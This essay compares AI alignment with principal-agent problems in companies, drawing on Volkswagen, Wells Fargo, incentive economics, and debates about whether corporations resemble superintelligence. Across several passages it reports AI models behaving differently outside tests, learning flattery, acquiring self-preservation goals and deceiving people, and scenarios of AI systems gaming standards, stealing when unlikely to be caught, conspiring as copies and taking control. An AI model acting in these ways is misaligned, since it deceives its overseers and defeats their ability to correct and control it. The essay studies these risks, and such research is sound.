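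Regulators wanted clean air and used a laboratory test as a proxy for it. Volkswagen's engineers knew which conditions the test covered and wrote software that turned on the full emissions controls only in those conditions. They would have had little reason to do this if the full controls had not used more fuel and worn out the exhaust filter. Likewise, a gap in testing allows an AI model to behave differently outside the tests, but something also has to reward the difference. For example, if developers penalise shortcuts only in recognisable tests, and shortcuts earn a higher reward on other training tasks, training will favour a model that distinguishes the two, even if nobody intends it.

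Volkswagen's concealment, by contrast, was deliberate. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, some engineers objected to the software, and a manager told them to continue and not to get caught. DuPont's executives likewise discussed what they knew before deciding to keep using PFOA. These decisions required people who understood the harm and accepted the risk of punishment. A model could mislead its overseers without deliberating, if misleading answers had scored well in training. The conduct of executives can't show whether models also plan to deceive.

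Because people at Volkswagen intended the cheating, the authorities also had ways to expose and deter it. The engineers who objected could have gone to a regulator, and prosecutors could threaten the others with prison. One manager, Oliver Schmidt, received a seven-year sentence in the United States. Such deterrence depends on a person who fears the penalty. Developers of an AI system can instead change what they reward and retrain it, which is far easier than reforming a carmaker, but they first have to notice the fault. Volkswagen's cheating was discovered through a test on an ordinary road, where the software did not detect that the car was being tested.

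## How incentives fail inside firms

Volkswagen's shareholders bore most of the cost of the software used to cheat on emissions tests, though they did not write it. Shareholders of a large company leave running it to managers, who leave most of the work to staff, and all of these people have their own interests. The *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot see all they do. The principal delegates to the agent, so a chief executive is the shareholders' agent and the staff's principal.

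*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of a mechanic who profits from replacing parts that a car doesn't need. The conflict of interest would do little harm if the car's owner knew as much as the mechanic, because the owner could then agree to pay only for necessary repairs. Employers, like the car's owner, may be unable to see how hard someone works (moral hazard) or to tell before hiring how able or honest someone is (adverse selection). Even when both sides know what happened, they may be unable to prove it in court.

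### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Employers usually respond by measuring some result and paying for it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 paper, shows how this goes wrong at an American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company counted returned cheques and letters of complaint, and tracked the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Customers complained when they got too little but mostly kept quiet when they got too much, and writing to a doctor to ask which of two operations a patient had undergone would have taken time.

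The company's annual raises did little to reward good work. Outstanding employees got 5 percent, nearly everyone else got 4, and those guilty of gross negligence got 3. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the raise entirely, so the company got good attendance. The rule still did nothing to shorten absences, since a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one.

Kerr blames schemes that reward the wrong behavior partly on managers' preference for simple numbers and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. He also suspects that some employers privately want the behavior they reward. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent, and 570 of the 598 cases completed in 1993 ended in a finding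 of incapacity. The fees may have biased these findings, but people may also bring such cases mainly when incapacity is already clear, and Kerr offers no comparison with a county that paid the same for either finding.

Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. A hospital might pay surgeons per operation and rely on their professional pride for careful work. Whether this succeeds depends on how much the payment draws effort away from careful work.

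*Goodhart's law* is the general form of Kerr's observation. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since Muir's hens laid more eggs and lived longer once he selected on the output of whole cages. The law also covers more than one way for a measure to fail. A company that promotes its top salesperson each month will partly be rewarding luck, even if everyone is honest. If staff invent sales to win the promotion, the measure fails because people are manipulating it, and the failure gets worse as the prize grows.

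### Why a bonus can be worse than no bonus

An employer might reasonably keep an imperfect measure and accept somewhat imperfect results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the results can be much worse than that. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays

wage = αx + β

where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed amount. The employee chooses how to work by weighing expected pay against the personal cost of the effort and the risk of uncertain pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so a fixed wage still gets some work out of them. In the main version of the model, an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on another. An employee with a fixed wage is therefore indifferent about how to split the time and will do as the employer asks.

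Suppose an employee works 10 hours, m of them on a task the employer can measure and u on one the employer can't, and the work is worth √(m × u). With a fixed wage, the employee gives each task 5 hours, and the work is worth √(5 × 5) = 5. If the employer adds a bonus of any size for the measured task, every hour moved to it raises the employee's pay without making the work harder. The employee then spends all 10 hours on the measured task, and the work is worth √(10 × 0) = 0.

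Neither a bigger bonus nor a more precise measure of the task would help. If a bigger bonus persuaded the employee to work 14 hours, all 14 would go to the measured task and the value would still be 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case is a fixed wage, even if the employee does not mind risk. They compare this with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and good writing to drill the skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a state test.

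The proof holds only if completely neglecting the unmeasured task makes the rest of the work worthless. If the value were m + 2√u instead, the best split of ten hours would be 9 on the measured task and 1 on the unmeasured task, for a value of 11. A bonus that moved all ten hours to the measured task would lower the value only to 10. If the bonus also led the employee to work four more hours on that task, the value would be 14, and the bonus would be worthwhile as long as the extra hours cost the employee less than 3.

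Tasks may also compete only partly for a person's effort. Suppose that each extra hour on the measured task takes c hours away from the unmeasured one, and that an hour is worth B₁ on the measured task and B₂ on the other. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus per hour is

α = B₁ − cB₂

Suppose two tasks are each worth 1 an hour to an employer, and each extra hour an employee spends on the task that earns a bonus takes c hours from the other. The best bonus is ½ when c is ½, and 0 when c is 1. If an extra hour on the first task instead adds half an hour to the other, c is −½ and the best bonus rises to 1.5. The employer therefore needs to know how a bonus for one task affects the rest of the job before setting it.

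The model could explain why so many companies pay fixed wages. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A manager paid by sales could neglect the restaurant at the company's expense, whereas a franchisee who let it decline would lose their own money. Electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff rather than outside representatives when each person's sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the model, though other theories of the firm might also explain them.

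Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies besides weaker bonuses. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and pay only the first person by results. Or it can restrict what employees may do during working hours, so that they are less tempted to neglect tasks that carry no bonus.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted its customers to rely on it for most of their financial needs. It tracked this by counting the products each household held, such as deposit accounts and credit cards, and executives promoted a target of eight. Branch staff could earn bonuses for meeting sales goals and risked their jobs if they fell short.

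In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published figures from Wells Fargo's own analysis. Employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. Some employees moved money out of customers' existing accounts to fund the new ones. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices, and it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. A wider review in 2017 raised the estimate to about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

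The deposit accounts in the 2016 figures counted in full towards the sales goals but were worth almost nothing to the bank, bringing in about $2 million in fees, or $1.30 each. The count also misled investors, because the bank had presented its products per household to them as a sign of success. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, secured $500 million of the 2020 settlement for investors.

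Staff at Wells Fargo not only neglected an unmeasured task but also produced the measured result without doing the work it was supposed to represent. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this, noting that an employer who fears manipulation must weigh the waste it causes against the real effort a bonus encourages. At Wells Fargo, the threat of dismissal worked like a very strong bonus, so lowering the cash payments alone might have changed little. The bank dropped its product sales goals for branch staff in October 2016, but according to the Justice Department, senior managers in the retail business had known about the problem since as early as 2002. This lends some support to Kerr's suspicion that employers sometimes tolerate what they claim to oppose.

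### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

An incomplete contract does not specify what each side must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a contract to supply peas that does not specify what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue there that a reward function is incomplete in the same way, since it differs from what the designer, the users and other affected people value. People leave gaps in contracts because they make mistakes, because courts could not enforce some terms, and because thinking of every case would take too much effort. Designers of AI systems leave gaps for similar reasons.

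Incomplete contracts usually work well enough between people because customs and laws fill the gaps. A man hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in his way, even though his contract never mentions vases, because he knows that his employer would be angry if he broke it and that a court would probably side with the employer. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes doesn't have those customs and laws to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can use them to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. Current language models can usually explain why the vase matters, but they may still break it if doing so earns a higher reward.

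Designers could instead try to close the gaps with more rules. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) explains why this is fragile. If removing a rule would let a company make more profit, the company's most profitable lawful plan lies at the limit of that rule. Strong optimisers under explicit rules therefore tend to end up at the edge of what is allowed, where a small drafting error can permit serious harm. LaCroix and Bengio recommend broad principles that people apply with judgement, and point out that neural networks succeeded at tasks such as translation where handwritten rules had failed. But a network that learns a principle from people's judgements is again learning from a proxy, and runs the same risk of learning to impress the judges.

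### When leaving something out becomes arbitrarily costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad things can get when an objective omits something people value. One of their examples is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but reward it only for the first two because the others are harder to measure.

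In the general model, people care about L attributes of the world and give a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them. Value rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them. The robot keeps changing the world until it has raised the proxy as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the final value will then be below any level u that anyone cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

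1. The set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is *compact* for every u. In this setting, that means no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state remains possible and worth at least u.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the proxy.

They also prove that a guarantee covering every such proxy requires the first condition.

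Suppose a website can trade its users' wellbeing, w, for revenue, r, one for one, with r + w at most 4, and its designer rewards only revenue. Let the total value be 10 − 2^(−r) − 2^(−w). Each further unit of either attribute then adds half as much value as the one before, and each further unit lost subtracts twice as much.

| Revenue | Wellbeing | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
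| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 10 | −6 | −54 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,014 |

Pursuing revenue helps at first, then does harm, and the harm has no limit. Changing either condition changes this result. If the value were r + w, the first condition would fail, because the value would stay at 4 in every row while revenue rose without limit. The website could then pursue revenue forever without making anyone worse off overall. If wellbeing could not fall below 0, the value would end at 8.94, where it started.

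The theorem applies to a system that can keep pushing an omitted attribute down and whose objective always favours more and is never revised, so it does not prove that every imperfect objective leads to disaster. An objective with a cap, such as earning a fixed amount, falls outside the theorem, although a system pursuing it might still damage wellbeing before reaching the cap. The employee in the ten-hour example could do no worse than neglect a task, but the robot can run down something people already have, so its damage can exceed the loss of its own services.

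Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people can benefit from an incomplete proxy by revising it. In the first row of the table, an extra unit of revenue is worth 16 times as much as an extra unit of wellbeing, so rewarding revenue makes sense. When both are at 2, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and the designer should stop the system or change the objective. This works if the system does not waste attributes the proxy omits for no gain, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with their ability to revise the objective. If the system may destroy wellbeing for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe instruction is to switch off immediately.

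### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Economic models of employment take the employee's interests as given. A bonus changes how much an action pays, but not what the employee wants. Wells Fargo's staff wanted to keep their jobs and earn money, so removing the sales goals removed their reason to open fake accounts. Training an AI model on a reward, by contrast, changes the network itself. If a reward for pleasing answers has taught a model to flatter people, it will keep flattering them after the reward stops, until developers train it to do otherwise.

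The fixed wage is a poor analogy for AI training for a related reason. An employee on a fixed wage already knows how to do the job and is willing to do some of it. But in reinforcement learning, giving every answer the same reward produces an average update of zero, so the model learns nothing. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to steer an already capable model only lightly.

Researchers also disagree about what the economic literature implies for the danger from AI. Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems game the standards people set for them, gain influence and eventually leave people unable to regain control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this does not fit what economists have learned about agency failures. Economists measure these failures by *agency rents*, the benefits an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to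 hire them, such as an afternoon off that the employer never notices. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting enormous rents. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. In his view, Hanson's argument assumes that institutions or rivals will be able to stop powerful AI systems from doing the same.

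Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted economists about this dispute for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano told them that his scenario does not require unusual rents, because AI systems could accumulate ordinary ones and use them later. The literature does not cover this later stage. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, economists do not count the death as an agency rent. Competition might keep the rents small, since an AI system is much easier to copy than a skilled worker.

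The literature is even less informative about accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody foresaw. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to reverse the acidification of the oceans uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all the economic models exclude such cases because they assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They add that results often depend on small details of a model, so a finding about salespeople may not apply to AI systems.

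Hanson answered that every theory makes simplifying assumptions and that real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do. He thinks people who expect AI to be radically different should have to argue for it. That is fair, but a model that assumes the principal foresees every action can't be evidence that unforeseen actions will be harmless. His point about real employers is stronger. Companies have long hired experts whose methods their managers don't understand, and most survive, though with help from courts, professional reputations and rival experts.

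In *Governing AI Agents*, law professor Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He imagines a user who tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the system should ask for permission or whether it may hand work to other systems. Kolt looks to agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, for principles that could fill these gaps. Those rules depend partly on the agent's fear of being sued, which a machine may not have, so he also calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible to overseers and to settle who is liable for harm.

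In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) adds that an AI system usually has several principals who want different things. A policing system with a well-specified objective and transparent workings could still serve the police at the expense of the people it monitors. LaCroix also says that people bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI system has no inherent values and gets its objective from its programmers. This is true of the objective used in training, but not of the goal the system learns from it.

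*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) puts more weight on goals that developers never chose. It cites evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people or other agents, and it argues that economists already have the right tools for studying this behaviour. If a finished system has a settled goal of its own and knows things its users do not, the economic models describe it better than they describe a network in training. But its users would still need to find out what it wants before they could design an incentive for it, whereas an employer can usually assume that an employee wants money.

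## How far a corporation resembles a superintelligent agent

The harm an agent can do by pursuing the wrong goal depends on its abilities. A dishonest mechanic can overcharge a few hundred car owners, while DuPont contaminated the drinking water of 70,000 people. People who fear an AI catastrophe are imagining an AI far more capable than DuPont, so we can learn about it from the history of companies only as far as their abilities are comparable.

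*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific discovery, wisdom and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or something else, but not a company or the scientific community. Although these groups can do things that no individual can, Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and a single person outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

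### Aircraft, Go and chess

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* specifies that their joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks on a higher level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, compares the gap between a quality superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and other animals.

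Companies come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles about AI risk, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can divide such work into pieces that individuals can handle. But a collective superintelligence would have to surpass current systems, including today's companies. Companies are further from quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with general relativity as Einstein did.

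In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves, and it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and their share prices often fall after a foolish decision because investors notice a mistake the company missed.

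In 2016, the company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but it did so by building a program, AlphaGo, rather than by pooling the skill of its staff. When Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares companies with AI, he therefore assumes that the companies use no AI, since the comparison would otherwise be circular.

Yudkowsky and Miles both mention a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and "the World", a team that anyone could join online. The team had a day to vote on each move. According to Microsoft, which hosted the game, more than 50,000 people voted, and the team lost after 62 moves.

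Kasparov's victory over the World team in 1999 suggests that large numbers of people do not produce the best strategy, but the game was much closer than the average voter's ability would lead one to expect. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves, yet Kasparov said he often could not tell who was winning and gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier, less organised World team. The 1999 team had Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who had recently become US women's champion. She collected analysis from amateurs and grandmasters in a public tree of possible moves and replies, and the team followed her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

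Good organisation therefore seems to have made the team stronger than its individual advisers. A tournament player who discussed the game afterwards was less impressed, because having a day per move lets anyone consult books and try variations on a real board, which removes much of a champion's usual advantage. We can't tell from the game which explanation is right. Either way, the team needed about four months to play it.

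### Throughput and reaction time

Miles distinguishes *throughput*, how much work a system completes in a given time, from *latency*, how long it takes to handle a single item. A one-terabyte disk that spends two days in the post delivers an average of about 46 million bits a second, roughly 800 times the rate of a dial-up internet connection. But the disk's recipient waits two days for the first bit, which dial-up delivers almost immediately.

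A company is like the disk. It can add up a million numbers quickly by giving each clerk a share, but it can't speed up work in which every step depends on the one before. By Amdahl's law, if 10 percent of a project consists of such steps, even an unlimited number of staff could finish it at most ten times as fast as one person. A company also can't react faster than its employees. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can respond as quickly as any other person, but the company's greater intelligence helps only if the company has already worked out a procedure, perhaps over months.

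Software has no such limit. According to the same guide, its components could be ten million times faster than neurons, although a whole AI system would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Miles thinks companies are controllable in large part because they react slowly, so even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

### A team that keeps its best idea

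A group can also improve on its members by asking everyone for an idea and keeping the best one. In Miles's model of this, the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If n people have independent ideas, the expected quality of the best is

100 + 20e(n)

where e(n) is the average distance of the best of n draws above the mean, in standard deviations. For two people, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 0.564, so the best idea averages about 111. For 100 people, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average gap of 5.015 deviations between the best and the worst. Half of that is about 2.51, which puts the best idea at 150. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 for 1,000 people, and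 hence a best idea of 165.

Miles's own simulation gave about 107, 125 and 135, which is lower than his stated distribution implies and would roughly fit a standard deviation of 11 instead of 20. His conclusion about diminishing returns still holds. With a standard deviation of 20, the first 99 extra people add 50 points, but the next 900 add only 15. The large team is more reliable than an individual but not more original, since one person working alone would have an idea worth 165 or more about once in 1,700 attempts.

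The model also overestimates companies because it assumes that people's ideas are independent. Colleagues often have the same training and make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their ideas is ρ, part of each idea's quality is common to the whole team and adding people improves only the rest, so the expected quality of the best idea is 100 + 20√(1 − ρ)e(n). With a correlation of one half, that is about 135 for 100 people, instead of 150.

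Someone must also recognise the best idea. If the ideas are independent and a manager's ratings have a correlation of r with the ideas' true quality, the top-rated idea has an expected quality of 100 + 20r·e(n).

| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Correlation of ½ between ideas, perfect judge | Independent ideas, judge with r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
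| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 10 billion | 229 | 191 | 164 |

With the weak judge, increasing the staff from 100 to 1,000 raises the result from 125 to 132. Keeping 100 people and finding a manager whose ratings correlate at 0.8 with true quality raises it to 140.

Miles illustrates the problem of recognition with the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. A commentator at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. A company of human Go players would probably have rejected it even if one of them had suggested it. A company depends less on its members' judgment when it can test ideas cheaply. A shop can try a thousand versions of its website and keep the one that sells most, even if nobody understands why it works. Testing a rocket is far more expensive, and a company can rarely try out a merger before committing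 to it.

The model doesn't account for people combining ideas, as Krush's team and Boeing's engineers did. But even a well-organised company depends on human minds that it cannot redesign. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could improve its own algorithms, run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and solve problems that need one very large brain rather than many people talking to each other.

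An AI only slightly smarter than a person might be much weaker than a company, though. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The relevant comparison for a slightly superhuman AI inventing better weapons by itself is therefore with a huge organisation rather than one person. This reasoning does not apply to a large number of AI systems working together, and Grace's best guess is that they would coordinate better than people do.

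### What restrains a corporation

Companies face restraints from inside and outside, in addition to their limited abilities. Their employees may refuse to do something that would harm employees themselves. Yudkowsky observes that even tobacco companies are made up of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. Such refusals protect outsiders less. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the emissions software, but the company used it anyway.

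Rivals, trading partners and governments can also oppose a company, and the people in them think as fast as its staff. Their opposition restrains the company only if someone strong enough is willing to act. The English East India Company defeated several Indian states and ruled much of the subcontinent with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

Officers can also be personally liable for what they do on the company's behalf. Suppose a crime would earn a company $500 million, with a 10 percent chance of detection and a fine of $1 billion if detected. The expected fine is $100 million, so the crime is worth $400 million to the company. But an executive who would get a $2 million bonus for it, and would pay $50 million to stay out of prison, faces an expected loss of $3 million and has good reason to refuse. Economists usually treat the conflict of interest between managers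 and shareholders as a cost, but in this case it protects the public. Liability deters less when harm takes decades to appear, as it did at DuPont.

### Which restraints would hold for an AI system

Employees are more likely to stop a harmful plan when each decides independently whether to take part. If a plan needs 20 employees and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all of them go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, with the same 10 percent chance of refusing but all responding in the same way, the chance is 90 percent. Copies might respond differently because they see different parts of the plan, but training has given them the same flaws. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful orders, perhaps more reliably than an average employee would. That would restrain executives who give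 such orders, but it would do little if the model itself had the harmful goal.

Rival AI systems might restrain one another as companies do. A participant in the debate over Grace's essay compared them to soldiers. In the sixteenth century, 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and a far smaller modern force could probably do the same. But no single soldier today could take over even a small city, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. A coup requires many soldiers to trust one another while breaking their promises to everyone else.

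The comparison assumes that no AI system gets far ahead and that AI systems cannot easily conspire. Yudkowsky argues that a two-month lead over the nearest rival could become decisive if the leading system began to think much faster than people. Copies of the same model might also trust one another more easily than plotting officers do.

A court can punish an AI system's owner but cannot imprison the system. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers penalties that could matter to a system that cares nothing about people but wants resources. Governments could fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. In Thompson's model, the system wants zinc that people own and can either buy it or steal it. It gains most from unpunished theft, less from buying, and least from punished theft. People will punish the system only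 if doing so leaves them better off than ignoring the theft.

Suppose buying is worth 5 to the system, unpunished theft is worth 10 and punished theft is worth −3. If people are certain to punish theft, the system will buy. If they detect and punish it with probability q, theft is worth 10 − 13q on average, which is more than 5 whenever q is below about 38 percent. A system that is good at hiding its actions might therefore steal even if people are willing to punish theft.

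Thompson argues that a system still faces some restraints even if people cannot punish it. If people can flee to a rival, a system that takes too much from them will lose future income. If they can't flee, a patient system will still leave them part of their output so that they keep producing. Even a system with no long-term stake in people may have to pay them in advance, because it can't steal goods they have not yet made. People are worse off in each successive case. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted system that people can neither punish nor escape.

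But these later restraints work only while people produce something that the system cannot get with fewer resources by other means. A system with its own robots for mining and refining zinc would have no reason to keep miners productive, and it might want the land and energy the miners use.

A company that replaces staff with AI is still a company in law, but some of the restraints on it weaken. Fewer people can refuse an order or report a crime. Executives are still liable, but prosecutors must often prove what the executives knew, and executives may know little about what their AI systems did. The company can also react at the speed of its software. This process is incomplete even at AI companies, since people still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic, which is about a quarter of the total. Outside restraints need not weaken as staff numbers fall, because governments could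 use AI to inspect companies or hold executives responsible for their systems' actions regardless of what they knew.

### Whether the argument for AI catastrophe also condemns corporations

Grace objects that the standard argument for AI catastrophe proves too much. In outline, the argument has three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because acceptable goals are hard to find and hard to instil.
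3. Such systems will be able to take control from humans, so the future will very likely be bad.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies are likely to pursue goals because doing so is useful to them. Nobody knows how to write down everything people want, and a company that pursues only revenue can seem useful until it has enough influence to harm society openly. Large companies can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. If the argument were sound, people should expect corporations to destroy humanity or take control of its future. Corporations cause real problems, but few people regard them as that kind of threat.

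She anticipates the reply that companies differ because they consist of humans, are not smart enough or do not act coherently enough. She says the argument about AI then has to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI systems but not to companies.

This shows that the argument is incomplete, but its conclusion could still be true. Grace thinks it is reasonable to worry about existential risk from AI (a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future), but does not see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Completing the argument requires evidence about AI for each proposed difference between AI systems and corporations. For example, Grace suspects that AI systems, like corporations, could lack coherence. An AI system working to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast well without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains.

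The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each employs only a small part of the human population, and its employees share its aims only partly and are hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein think extremely well-coordinated companies could become dangerous. By contrast, they expect developers to keep building more capable AI until some system can overpower everyone.

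Their reply supplies the premise Grace asked for, but the argument now depends heavily on it. The best-idea model and the limits on reaction time help explain why a company's abilities level off as it grows. They do not show how far AI abilities will grow or whether people will be able to keep up.

The participant who raised the example of soldiers also objected that the level of ability needed for a takeover will rise as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to check others. Jenner and Treutlein's side answered that AI may improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. They added that people could lose control gradually, still owning the economy on paper but finding it increasingly hard to get what they want. The participant replied that people already deal with companies and states that outsmart them, and sometimes buy useless products because of clever marketing,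 yet are far better off than in the Stone Age. That may hold only up to a point, as in the example of the website whose pursuit of revenue benefited everyone at first and then did increasing harm.

Another response to Grace is that governments are a better comparison than corporations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the greatest dangers should come from the most powerful organisations, whether they consist of people or of AI systems. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on very many people. But no government has ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The person who proposed this comparison is unsure whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument for AI risk.

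Comparing corporations with governments makes the seemingly reassuring record of corporations less so. Companies might also have built nuclear arsenals if governments had allowed it, so their relatively mild record is partly due to state control. A commenter objected that governments are supposed to serve their citizens, while companies answer to a narrower group. But this makes the harm that governments have done more worrying, because organisations with a broader purpose caused it. Governments are also restrained by rivals of similar strength and by people within them who can refuse orders, yet these restraints have not prevented wars and famines that killed millions. They have so far prevented anything worse, although nobody could have observed a complete failure, because it would have left no survivors.

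## Whether selection shapes firms and AI systems

Companies that keep losing money close, and their customers go to rivals. If this is a form of natural selection, then the evolution and corporation analogies describe the same process, and someone who cites both counts the same evidence twice.

### Profit-seeking without the intention

In 1950 most economists assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody facing an uncertain future can know which action will be most profitable. He thought economists could give up the assumption and keep most of their predictions, because firms that make losses disappear whatever their owners intended.

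Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the people stranded there would set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that they have not adjusted their staff. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour.

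The same filter can favour harmful conduct. As an invented example, suppose half the firms in an industry treat their waste and half dump it. Each year, 20 percent of the firms that treat waste fail because of the extra cost, compared with 10 percent of those that dump it. After ten years, 11 percent of the treaters and 35 percent of the dumpers remain, so dumpers make up 76 percent of the survivors. This can happen even if no firm changes its policy and no owner chose dumping for profit.

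Alchian's filter is looser than profit maximisation. A firm only has to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors, so some firms will pass even if all of them perform poorly. Luck also explains more than people expect. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are level again. The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is about √(2/πN), so roughly 80 of the million pairs would be playing after ten years and 8 after a thousand. A company's survival for a century is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how many companies started at the same time.

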